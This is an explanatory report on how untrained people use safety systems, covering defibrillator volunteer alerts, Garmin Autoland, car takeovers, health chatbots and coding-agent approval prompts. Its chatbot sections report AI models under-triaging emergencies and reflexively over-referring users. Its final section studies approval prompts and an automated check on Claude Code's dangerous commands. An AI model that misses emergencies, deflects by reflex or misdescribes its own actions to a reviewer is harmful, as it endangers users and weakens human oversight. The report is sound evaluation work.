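Stieglis, Zijlstra and colleagues, in *Alert system-supported lay defibrillation and basic life-support for cardiac arrest at home*, compared the region before and after the system arrived, with 785 AEDs and 5,735 volunteers by the end. They looked mainly at people who collapsed at home and whose first recorded rhythm was ventricular fibrillation:

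| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survived to leave hospital | 55 of 214 (26%) | 87 of 224 (39%) |
| Median time from emergency call to first shock | 11.7 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| No CPR before the ambulance arrived | 22% | 9% |

On average, the first shock came 2.6 minutes sooner. In public places, where bystanders are more common, survival stayed at about half.

The volunteers' contribution to the improvement at home is hard to measure. Municipalities joined when they had enough AEDs and trained people, not by random assignment. In June 2009, just before the first of them joined, the national police put AEDs in all patrol cars. The share of patients at home first shocked by a police officer or similar responder rose from 22% to 40%, while volunteers with an AED shocked 16%. Stieglis and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the period when the police already had AEDs.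 Survival was still 1.4 times as high after the system arrived, but the confidence interval ran from 0.98 to 2.0, so the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The volunteers probably saved lives, but they should not get credit for the full rise from 26% to 39%.

A randomized trial in Stockholm, described in the same review, gives firmer evidence on CPR. Researchers activated the alert for only some patients. Someone started CPR before the ambulance, fire service or police arrived in 62% of cases with the alert and 48% without it. Alerting volunteers therefore gets more patients CPR, although according to the review such gains do not always improve survival.

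In SAMBA, a later Swedish trial, an app randomly assigned each patient's volunteers either to collect the nearest AED or to go directly to the patient and start CPR. *Effect of Smartphone Dispatch of Volunteer Responders on Automated External Defibrillators* (2023) reports the results for 947 cardiac arrests. Bystanders attached an AED to 13.2% of patients in the first group and 9.5% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the app sent volunteers to both groups, the trial cannot show whether sending them is worthwhile.

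Only 31% of the volunteers who used the app followed its instructions, which made the comparison less clear. According to Karolinska Institutet (2022), the researchers think this is because many volunteers have a defibrillator nearby and decide for themselves what suits the situation. The volunteers may well be right to do so, since they know whether the office with the defibrillator is locked and the app may not have that information. But a planner cannot assume that assigning two thirds of the volunteers to fetch defibrillators means that many will arrive.

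Watches and volunteers could work well together, because a watch can report a collapse that nobody saw and a volunteer can get there before the ambulance. The obstacle is false calls. A dispatcher who alerts volunteers has usually heard a caller describe the patient, but when a watch calls, there may be nobody to question. If most of those calls are false, volunteers would often go out at night to people who had only slept on one arm, and many would presumably stop coming. PhoneArena (2026) reports that since June 2026, a Pixel Watch that detects a crash, a fall or a loss of pulse also texts contacts the wearer has chosen. A neighbour on that list might know that the wearer is out skiing, or have a key to the flat.

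## Emergency landing systems: one button for a passenger

Garmin Emergency Autoland flies a small aircraft to an airport and lands it when the pilot no longer can. A passenger can start it by pressing one button. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, Garmin designed it in response to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure. The pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours before the plane crashed, killing all six people on board.

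Autoland was first certified in May 2020. More than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now have it (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). Many of these aircraft normally fly with a single pilot, and if that pilot collapses, the others on board may not know how to fly.

Passengers have occasionally landed aircraft without such a system. *Miracle in the Air*, a podcast episode from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how Darren Harrison, who had never flown an aircraft, took over when the pilot lost consciousness. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that in October 2024 a passenger without a pilot's licence landed a twin-engine King Air in Bakersfield, California, with a controller's guidance, after the 78-year-old pilot's heart stopped. The aircraft ran off the runway onto grass, according to AIN's *Passenger Lands King Air C90 after Pilot Medical Incapacitation Issue*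 (2024). These passengers had to find the radio, follow a stranger's instructions and handle an aircraft for the first time. Because these are cases where the passenger succeeded, they are weak evidence of the average passenger's chances.

### From the button to the runway

The button's position depends on the aircraft. AOPA's *Hands off*, a pilot's account of a demonstration flight, describes a switch under a plastic guard on the Piper M600's instrument panel and a large red button in the Cirrus Vision Jet's ceiling, within reach of the front and middle rows. *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Epic E1000 AX has several buttons around the cabin. This seems sensible, because some untrained people took a long time to find a defibrillator's power button.

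Autoland can also start by itself in three situations:

- The pilot has not touched anything for some time. The screens ask "Are you alert?", and if nobody responds, the aircraft descends to an altitude with breathable air before Autoland takes over.
- The cabin loses pressure. The aircraft begins an emergency descent at once, normally to 15,000 feet, and Autoland follows unless someone has cancelled the descent.
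- The aircraft is flying erratically. The autopilot levels it, and Autoland starts if the pilot still does not intervene.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) describes what happens after activation. The aircraft transmits the emergency code 7700 and broadcasts a Mayday call in a synthetic voice. It then usually flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic. Meanwhile, the system looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles (370 km), or within fuel range if that is shorter. It compares runways by length, width and surface, and accounts for wind, weather and terrain. It considers only airports with a published satellite-guided approach and is unlikely to pick one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year.

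After choosing where to land, the system broadcasts the airport, the runway and the number of minutes until landing. It flies the approach, lowers the wheels and flaps, raises the nose just before touchdown, and brakes to a stop. On most installations, it then shuts down the engine or engines. It also announces that a disabled aircraft is blocking the runway.

The system cannot detect other aircraft or follow a controller's instructions, and it will not abandon a landing if something is on the runway, so controllers and other pilots have to keep its path clear. This design shifts some of the work from the passenger to trained people on the ground and in nearby aircraft. The system also has technical limits that passengers without flying skills could not make up for. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* says that if the satellite signal fails, the aircraft continues straight ahead and does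 not attempt to land until the signal returns.

### What the passenger sees and does

After activation, the screens change from a pilot's display to one for passengers. The engine gauges disappear, and the passenger sees a simple map, the time until landing, the remaining fuel in hours, and the airport's everyday name. A voice gives the same information through the headsets and the cockpit speaker. Short videos explain how to fasten a seat belt, stow loose objects, use a headset and, after landing, open the door.

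The display also states that no action is required. The passenger does not have to:

- steer, or control the speed or altitude
- choose an airport or judge the weather
- tune the radio or speak to a controller
- lower the wheels, brake or stop the engine

Passengers who want to talk to a controller can put on a front-seat headset and hold down a large microphone symbol on a touchscreen. This is partly to keep them occupied. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the touchscreen was meant to keep people's hands away from the flight controls and the button that disconnects the autopilot. "You didn't want frantic passengers trying to do things they shouldn't do," he said.

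Garmin's engineers at first wanted to ignore the passengers and concentrate on landing the aircraft. They changed their minds after human-factors studies and after taking dozens of non-pilot colleagues on flights and asking what they would want to see. The feedback was useful, but avionics company employees flying with a healthy pilot are a favourable sample. No trial comparable to the defibrillator experiments appears to have measured how many untrained passengers find the button, how long they take, or how many then leave the controls alone.

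The passenger must still judge whether the pilot can fly. This is easy if the pilot is unconscious, and Autoland would probably start by itself eventually. It is harder if the pilot has had a stroke but is still moving the controls. The system may detect nothing wrong in that case, so the button matters most when the passenger is least sure whether to press it. The passenger could easily delay for fear of embarrassing the pilot. A briefing before take-off could help by telling passengers to press the button if they are in doubt, because a healthy pilot can cancel Autoland.

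The passenger may also have to do physical work that the phrase "no action required" does not cover. Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European aviation regulator, warns that the controls move by themselves and must be clear of hands, feet and anything else. If the pilot has slumped onto the controls, the passenger may have to pull the pilot back.

On the Vision Jet, the passenger may have to use a second device. If the system finds no suitable runway, the screens display instructions and an animation for pulling a red handle that releases a parachute for the whole aircraft. This request is much more alarming than the first, and it appears after the screens have displayed a message that there is nothing to do.

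### Undoing an accidental press

A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time with a single press of either the autopilot key or the red disconnect button on the control yoke. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, the system takes control up to 10 seconds after someone presses the Autoland button and two minutes after an automatic activation. Piper chose almost no delay after a press, while Cirrus chose a few seconds. A pilot who cancels should tell the controllers, who may already have heard the Mayday call.

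A passenger could cancel the landing by accident, since the buttons that cancel it work for anyone. A message then appears explaining how to restart it. Activating the system unnecessarily when the pilot is healthy causes some confusion on the radio, but accidentally cancelling the landing when the pilot is unconscious could kill everyone on board unless someone notices the message or the system starts again. It therefore makes sense to put the activation button where passengers can reach it and leave cancellation to controls that pilots already know.

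### The first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 pm, according to heise's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. It was flying to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft rapidly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet, according to its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, quoted in Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*. Both pilots put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. The emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically, and the crew decided to leave the system on. It landed them at their planned destination at 2:19 pm.

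The system's radio calls wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation" because its scripted messages have no version for a conscious crew. Another pilot in the area heard someone on the emergency frequency report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask. The tower controller still told other aircraft that the King Air had no radio, and closed the airport for the landing. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* cites a local television report that the fire department was puzzled because neither man needed treatment.

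A more accurate message would be easy to write. The system can identify what activated it, but it cannot determine the pilots' condition. It could announce a loss of cabin pressure and say that the crew's condition is unknown. Controllers would still clear the runway, and they would have a reason to listen for a pilot.

The landing is good evidence that the automated part works outside a test, in cloud, over mountains and in icing conditions. But it is only one landing, and most of the evidence for the system's reliability still comes from testing, which had included about 800 automatic landings by early 2020. The landing is not evidence about the passenger's part, because there was no passenger and nobody pressed the button.

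No second case seems to have followed. In mid-October 2026, Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only one recorded real-world activation. Garmin describes it slightly more narrowly in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, as the first use "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency", which leaves open whether pilots had cancelled earlier activations.

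The FAA said it was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, said only that it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Neither appears to have published findings since.

### Who answers for a system that the pilots left on

The crew's decision was controversial because the King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation". Buffalo River Aviation relies on a rule that lets the pilot in command depart from any regulation as far as an emergency requires. The company says the crew left the system on because of cloud, mountains, ice, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and Autoland's "all-or-nothing" design. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may activate Autoland and that its use is prohibited unless there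 is an emergency. This does not quite settle whether healthy pilots may use it in a real emergency.

The restriction exists because Autoland was approved with less redundancy than airliners' automatic landing systems, which need two or three independent sets of key equipment. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept this because a flight that has lost its only pilot will probably crash anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland failed once in 1,000 landings and two healthy pilots crashed once in 100,000. Autoland would then greatly improve the chances of passengers whose only pilot was unconscious, but using it in place of two healthy pilots would be 100 times as dangerous.

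Nobody outside Garmin and the regulators seems to know the real figure, and the crew's odds that day were surely worse than on a normal flight. Lack of oxygen can also impair pilots' judgement without their noticing, so a crew that has just lost cabin pressure has some reason to distrust its judgement even if it feels fine. Leaving the system on for the first few minutes therefore seems easy to defend, but it is less clear that the crew should have left it on all the way to the runway.

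Some readers of Niles's *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)* objected that the crew had tied up controllers, other aircraft and emergency services when no pilot was incapacitated. Others replied that cancelling an emergency halfway through, with the cause still unknown, could have added to the confusion. Both points are reasonable, but the first is partly a complaint about the system's design, because the pilots could transmit only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled Autoland.

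Buffalo River Aviation also says that its pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong. To do that, they would have needed to recognize a problem. According to The Air Current, the flight manual describes the system only in general terms and omits, for example, that it will not abandon a landing. A pilot waiting for it to climb away from a blocked runway might wait too long. It is also unclear whether any aircraft operator has formal training for supervising Autoland. The two men were qualified pilots, but as supervisors of Autoland they resembled one-time operators.

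According to The Air Current, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had failed, whether or not they had enough information to supervise the system. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, points out that only a person or an organisation can be accountable. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for entire flights, asks what information or capability someone needs before they can fairly be held accountable. By that standard, the crew should answer for choosing to leave Autoland on, while Garmin and the FAA should answer for what the manual left out and for the limits on the radio. Legal liability is a separate question. Straub says Garmin is learning from the event.

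A passenger who presses the button is in a much simpler position. They have no flying skills, nobody expects them to supervise the landing, and it would be unreasonable to blame them for a bad one.

### Drivers and robotaxi riders

Some cars do require an occupant to take over. With *conditional automation*, the car drives itself on certain roads and the driver may look away, but must resume control on request. If the driver does not respond, United Nations rules for automated lane keeping require the car to start bringing itself to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before doing so, unless there is a severe failure.

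Ten seconds is enough for many drivers but not for all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over from an automated car when nothing was urgent, and the takeovers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Drivers react faster when the situation is urgent, but they may have a hand on the wheel before they have understood the traffic. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly if they were using a handheld device. A driver facing a first real takeover request lacks that experience and may also be reading a message on a phone.

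A robotaxi does not hand control to its rider. The rider can call support staff or ask the car to pull over, but the car decides where it can stop. This suits someone who feels ill or wants to get out. It is less useful to a rider who sees a danger the car has missed, because a request to pull over does not make the car brake immediately. Still, a car can usually make a passenger safer by stopping, whereas an aircraft without a working pilot has to land first.

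## Chatbots asked whether something is an emergency

A passenger who presses the Autoland button does not have to enter any information, because the aircraft's instruments already measure its position, height and fuel. A chatbot has no such instruments, so someone who asks it whether their chest pain is an emergency has to supply nearly every fact it uses. They also have to judge whether its answer is right. Both tasks require medical knowledge that a person who needs to ask probably lacks.

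*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. It also cites an analysis of Microsoft Copilot conversations, in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when it is harder to reach a doctor.

### People with a chatbot and people without one

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of how well ordinary people manage both tasks. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned each to one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

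Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

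| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

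On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with a chatbot, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming at least one relevant condition.

Out of 100 cases, the models could name a relevant condition in about 95 and did so in conversation in about 69, but participants listed one in only about 34. More cases went wrong after the model had mentioned a relevant condition than before. It is hard to blame the participants, because the models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them relevant, and a layperson had little basis for choosing among them. The conditions participants listed were relevant 38.7% of the time, barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

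The models were the larger problem in choosing a course of action, which matters more in an emergency. They chose wrongly in about 44% of cases even when given all the facts, and involving a person lowered the success rate by roughly another 12 points. This split is approximate, because some participants probably ignored bad advice and chose correctly anyway.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes a participant given a gallstones scenario. The participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the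 model suggested indigestion.

Two conversations show how much GPT-4o's advice can depend on a few words. Both participants had read about a student with a sudden, very severe headache, which was meant to indicate bleeding around the brain. One wrote of a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and light that hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark room. The other also described a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room or call emergency services.

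The first participant didn't mention that the headache was sudden, presumably without knowing that it mattered. A doctor would have asked, but GPT-4o did not. GPT-4o also underrated the symptoms it was told about. The first participant reported neck stiffness and light sensitivity, which the model linked to meningitis in its answer to the second participant. We can't be sure that the wording caused the difference between the two answers, because a model can give different answers to the same message.

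The mistake was hard for the first participant to catch because the answer was calm, plausible and easy to follow, and gave no sign that a question had gone unasked. One participant in the trial explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better, including one who withheld a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestions, and one who steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone.

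The trial has two main limitations. Participants imagined an illness, whereas a real patient can feel where it hurts but may be too frightened to describe it well. The models also date from 2024. OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions should help draw out facts that users omit, but will not necessarily help users recognise the right answer. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models' higher test scores will lead to better results with real people. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the senior author, Adam Mahdi, plans further studies of how performance changes over time.

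Repeating the trial with AI models playing the patients could give misleading results, though it would be cheaper. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their scores on individual scenarios were also unrelated to those of the human participants.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that began two days later. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms only and another that added test results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether anyone had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care,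 such as poor insurance, which produced 960 answers in total.

For each case, ChatGPT Health had to choose among monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers. ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* clear emergencies 33 of 64 times (51.6%), meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In all 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also *over-triaged* patients who could safely stay at home in 83 of 128 answers (64.8%), mostly by suggesting a routine appointment and never by sending them to an emergency department.

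The 51.6% figure comes from only two patients, one with a worsening asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 answers. The study therefore suggests a weakness with patients who are deteriorating but do not yet look severely ill, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. In the asthma case, the model identified a warning sign in the blood results but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

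Users can also influence the answer without realising it. In borderline cases, adding a comment such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all the changed recommendations stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

The missed emergencies were errors by the model, because every prompt set out the facts clearly and in order. In Bean's trial, the failures often came from the exchange between user and model. The model could have given the right answer, but it did not get the facts or did not get its answer across to the user. A developer can find the model's own errors with written cases, but needs real users to find failures in the exchange. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect ChatGPT Health to do no better with real users, who leave things out, though in an actual conversation the model could also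 ask for the missing facts.

OpenAI replied that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, which it continues to update, Pulse Today reported. The company says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). That disclaimer doesn't cover someone who only wants to know whether to go to hospital. OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted by Ramaswamy and colleagues, described helping to decide how urgently to encourage users to see a clinician.

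### What a retest found

The objection about typical use has some force. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the prompt demanded a single letter from A to D and told the model to choose one even if it would normally ask questions. They gave the same cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording and the form of the answer. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they did not retest the product itself. For the same two emergency patients, the models under-triaged this often:

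| | Answer as one letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | 21% | 50% |

The 17% may not be an improvement on ChatGPT Health. It comes from one variant of each case, and on those same variants ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of four.

The 50% is less alarming than it looks. None of these answers told the patient to wait for days. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. The AI judges counted this as care within 24 to 48 hours. A physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe and doubted that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. The asthma case produced most of the original errors, so the 51.6%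 depends heavily on a label that doctors disagree about.

This is a good defence of the models' medical knowledge, but a weaker one of their answers as instructions for a frightened person. To follow advice such as "go if your reading is above 250", the user has to find a meter, take a reading, compare it with the threshold and then decide. Sixty percent of the free-text answers made urgent care depend on information the model did not have. A doctor can see that such a plan covers the dangerous possibilities, but the patient has to carry it out, and the study cannot show how many would because it included no patients.

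### Designs that ask less of the user

A chatbot can take over part of the user's work by asking questions before it gives advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with three current models and four scripted patients. One patient opened with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later revealed that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin. Without special instructions, the models gave self-care advice in 9 of 12 conversations before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask first, they did not do this in any conversation.

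The instruction also told the models to end with a short summary that the patient could read to a clinician. They did so in 10 of 12 conversations, compared with none before. Such a summary could help a frightened caller who has to explain everything again to a dispatcher.

A model told to ask questions first may still not ask the right ones. With that instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. Asking first may also matter less when the user's own words sound alarming. All three models responded to "chest hurt" with a list of emergency signs and some questions even without the instruction, and adding it made less difference than in the other cases. The people most at risk are probably those who, like the diabetic patient, have already offered a harmless explanation for their symptoms.

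Some symptom checkers have long worked by asking users questions. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* describes Symptomate, a free public website that offers a structured questionnaire or a conversation with an AI model and then recommends one of five levels of care. People completed 116,890 assessments in 28 weeks of 2025, so many users are willing to answer questions. That count excludes people who quit before finishing.

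A second way to reduce the burden is to begin with a single instruction. In an example from Hua, Na and Ayubcha, a person wrote only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. ChatGPT replied with advice to sit down, sip water and perhaps eat, then a long list of reasons to call 911, then possible harmless causes, and finally several questions. Each part was reasonable, but the user needed to answer the questions, and a dizzy person might never reach them.

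Telling a model to be direct helps, but it is not enough. In *CARE-Bench*, a test of 11 models on 269 stages of patients' accounts, a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented improved the overall performance of nearly every model. But when the right response was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the answers given with this instruction did so, and the models often recommended care too early instead.

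A chatbot can use both designs, choosing between them based on the first message. If that message contains a clear danger sign, such as crushing chest pain or weakness on one side of the body, the reply should open by telling the user to call an ambulance. Otherwise, it should open with two or three questions. Experience with telephone CPR suggests that these questions should ask about things people can observe, such as whether they can walk steadily, and that the system should draw the conclusion.

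The most forceful design stops the conversation and shows only how to reach emergency services, so the user has one thing to do and no long answer to interpret. If the problem is minor, however, stopping leaves the user without help, and they may learn to understate their symptoms. The chatbot also relies on the user to make the call. A watch can call for help itself when its wearer does not respond, but a user who goes silent after a chatbot's warning may already be on the phone.

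### Users in a mental-health crisis

People in a mental-health crisis may be unable to describe their problem or judge the chatbot's answer. Some do not recognise that they are ill. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) note in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* that a person with mania may want to discuss a grand plan, and a person with paranoia their persecutors, without mentioning their health at all. It would be unreasonable to rely on these users to notice a bad answer. The system has to detect the danger from the conversation, and its maker is responsible for whether it does.

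Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots 112 written cases, from routine problems to emergencies. The chatbots understated the urgency in 23 of their 415 answers to emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In many of these answers, they identified severe deterioration but gave too much weight to the absence of a standard sign such as active suicidal intent. They reported high confidence in all 23, so displaying the model's confidence would not have helped anyone spot the errors.

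The result is encouraging, but the test was easy in an important way because the messages contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words. Someone in crisis may type only one line. In the main test, the chatbots were also told that their job was psychiatric triage.

A common safeguard is to refer the user to a crisis line. ChatGPT Health displays a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988, the US suicide and crisis lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, each in 16 variants. For ten of the cases, the banner did not appear in any of the 16 answers. For one 27-year-old who had thought of a specific method, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, but in none when the message also contained normal blood results, which have no bearing on whether such a person needs a crisis line.

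The user still got advice without the banner. In all 32 answers about this patient, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. But a banner with a number to call is much easier to use than a paragraph of advice, and users cannot make up for a missing banner if they don't know it should have appeared. A fixed rule that shows the banner whenever someone mentions suicidal thoughts would produce more unnecessary banners, but each one would inconvenience the user very little.

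Another approach is to alert a person the user chose in advance, as a Pixel Watch can after it loses its wearer's pulse. The user would then not have to ask for help. But this is a much bigger step than showing a phone number, because a false alert reveals a private conversation to a friend or relative. The user should therefore agree to it while well and know roughly what would trigger an alert, though some people may then avoid saying those things.

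### The case against over-referral

A developer worried about missed emergencies could tell the chatbot to send people to a doctor whenever it is unsure. Current models already tend to err toward urgency in mental health, where 97% of the 786 wrong answers that Weilnhammer and colleagues counted were too urgent. The tendency is less consistent in physical medicine, where ChatGPT Health rated some cases too urgent and others not urgent enough.

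Some over-referral is justified, because a missed emergency can kill, while an unnecessary appointment usually just wastes time and money. Bean's participants tended to underestimate how urgent their scenarios were, with or without a chatbot, so a push towards more urgent care would have helped many of them. The trial found no significant evidence that chatbots made people overestimate the urgency.

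Science News reports that ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health questions a day. If one in 1,000 led to a needless emergency visit, hospitals would see 40,000 extra patients daily. Crowded emergency departments are associated with delays and worse outcomes, so some of the people harmed would be patients who never used a chatbot.

Advice to see a professional also gives users almost no information about their own case if it appears in nearly every answer, and they may well stop reading it. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted how often 27 models gave this advice when answering mental-health questions. The rate ranged from 63.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.7% for Grok 4.3, and seemed to reflect each developer's style more than the question. Someone in a mental-health crisis who wanted to talk and got only a phone number might also give up on asking for help.

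A more cautious chatbot misses fewer emergencies but sends more people to care they don't need. More information can reduce both errors, at least in some cases. When ChatGPT Health had only the symptoms of a mild viral sore throat, it recommended too much care in 13 of 16 answers. When it also had a negative strep test and a normal blood count, it did so in none. People at home rarely have such results, but a chatbot can ask them how long the fever has lasted and whether they can swallow.

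## Approval prompts: whether people stop a dangerous command

A chatbot that underestimates the seriousness of a headache does harm only if someone follows its advice, but an AI agent acts by itself, so its maker has to decide which actions need the user's permission. The usual tool is the approval prompt, which holds back an action until the user says yes or no. The best evidence on whether people use these prompts to prevent harm comes from coding agents, which write software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Most of their users are programmers, but someone who has never programmed can ask one to build a website and may then face the same prompts.

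### What the user sees

Anthropic's coding agent is called Claude Code. In its manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the internet, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation has the heading "Bash command", after the program that runs typed commands. Below that are a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a question asking whether to proceed. The user has four options:

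- yes
- yes, and don't ask again about commands like this one
- yes, and let an automated check review commands from now on
- no

Three of the four options approve the command, and two of those also reduce future questions. Answering "no" stops the agent unless the person adds a comment, which the agent then uses as guidance to continue.

Acting is the easiest of the four oversight tasks here because it takes one keypress, but judging is much harder. The agent writes the description of the command, so a user who reads only that line relies on the agent's account of its own action. To check the description, the user has to understand the command. `rm -rf ~` deletes everything in the user's home folder, but it looks no more alarming than `npm test` to someone who has never seen either command.

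### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

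Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Auto mode, the automated check that users can switch to from the prompt, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were blocked only by the check and six only by a tester, which gives the other counts in this table:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
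| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

These results show only what share of dangerous commands each side stopped, because Anthropic does not report how many safe commands each side refused in this study. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. If the current version is similar, it did not stop 89% of dangerous commands by blocking indiscriminately.

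The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but an independent replication would be valuable because Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the check the default.

The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation is the obvious explanation, but tiredness could also have contributed. So could differences between people, if those who click through prompts quickly also see more of them.

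### What this implies for a first-time user

For a one-time operator, the 17% matters more than the 5%. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands before a long run of prompts could have worn down their attention, so being new to the prompts is evidently not enough to make people careful. Even if a designer kept everyone as alert as they were at the start of the session, the safeguard would still fail most of the time.

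Professional testers may have already had a habit of clicking through prompts. A complete beginner would not have this habit and might read the first prompt more carefully, but would be less able to tell what the command does. Some beginners also skip the prompts almost from the start. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

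The study recorded only the testers' answers, so we can't determine from it why they approved the commands. Some may not have read the prompt, some may have misunderstood it, and some may have understood it and not cared. Prompting less often might help the first group, and plainer wording might help the second.

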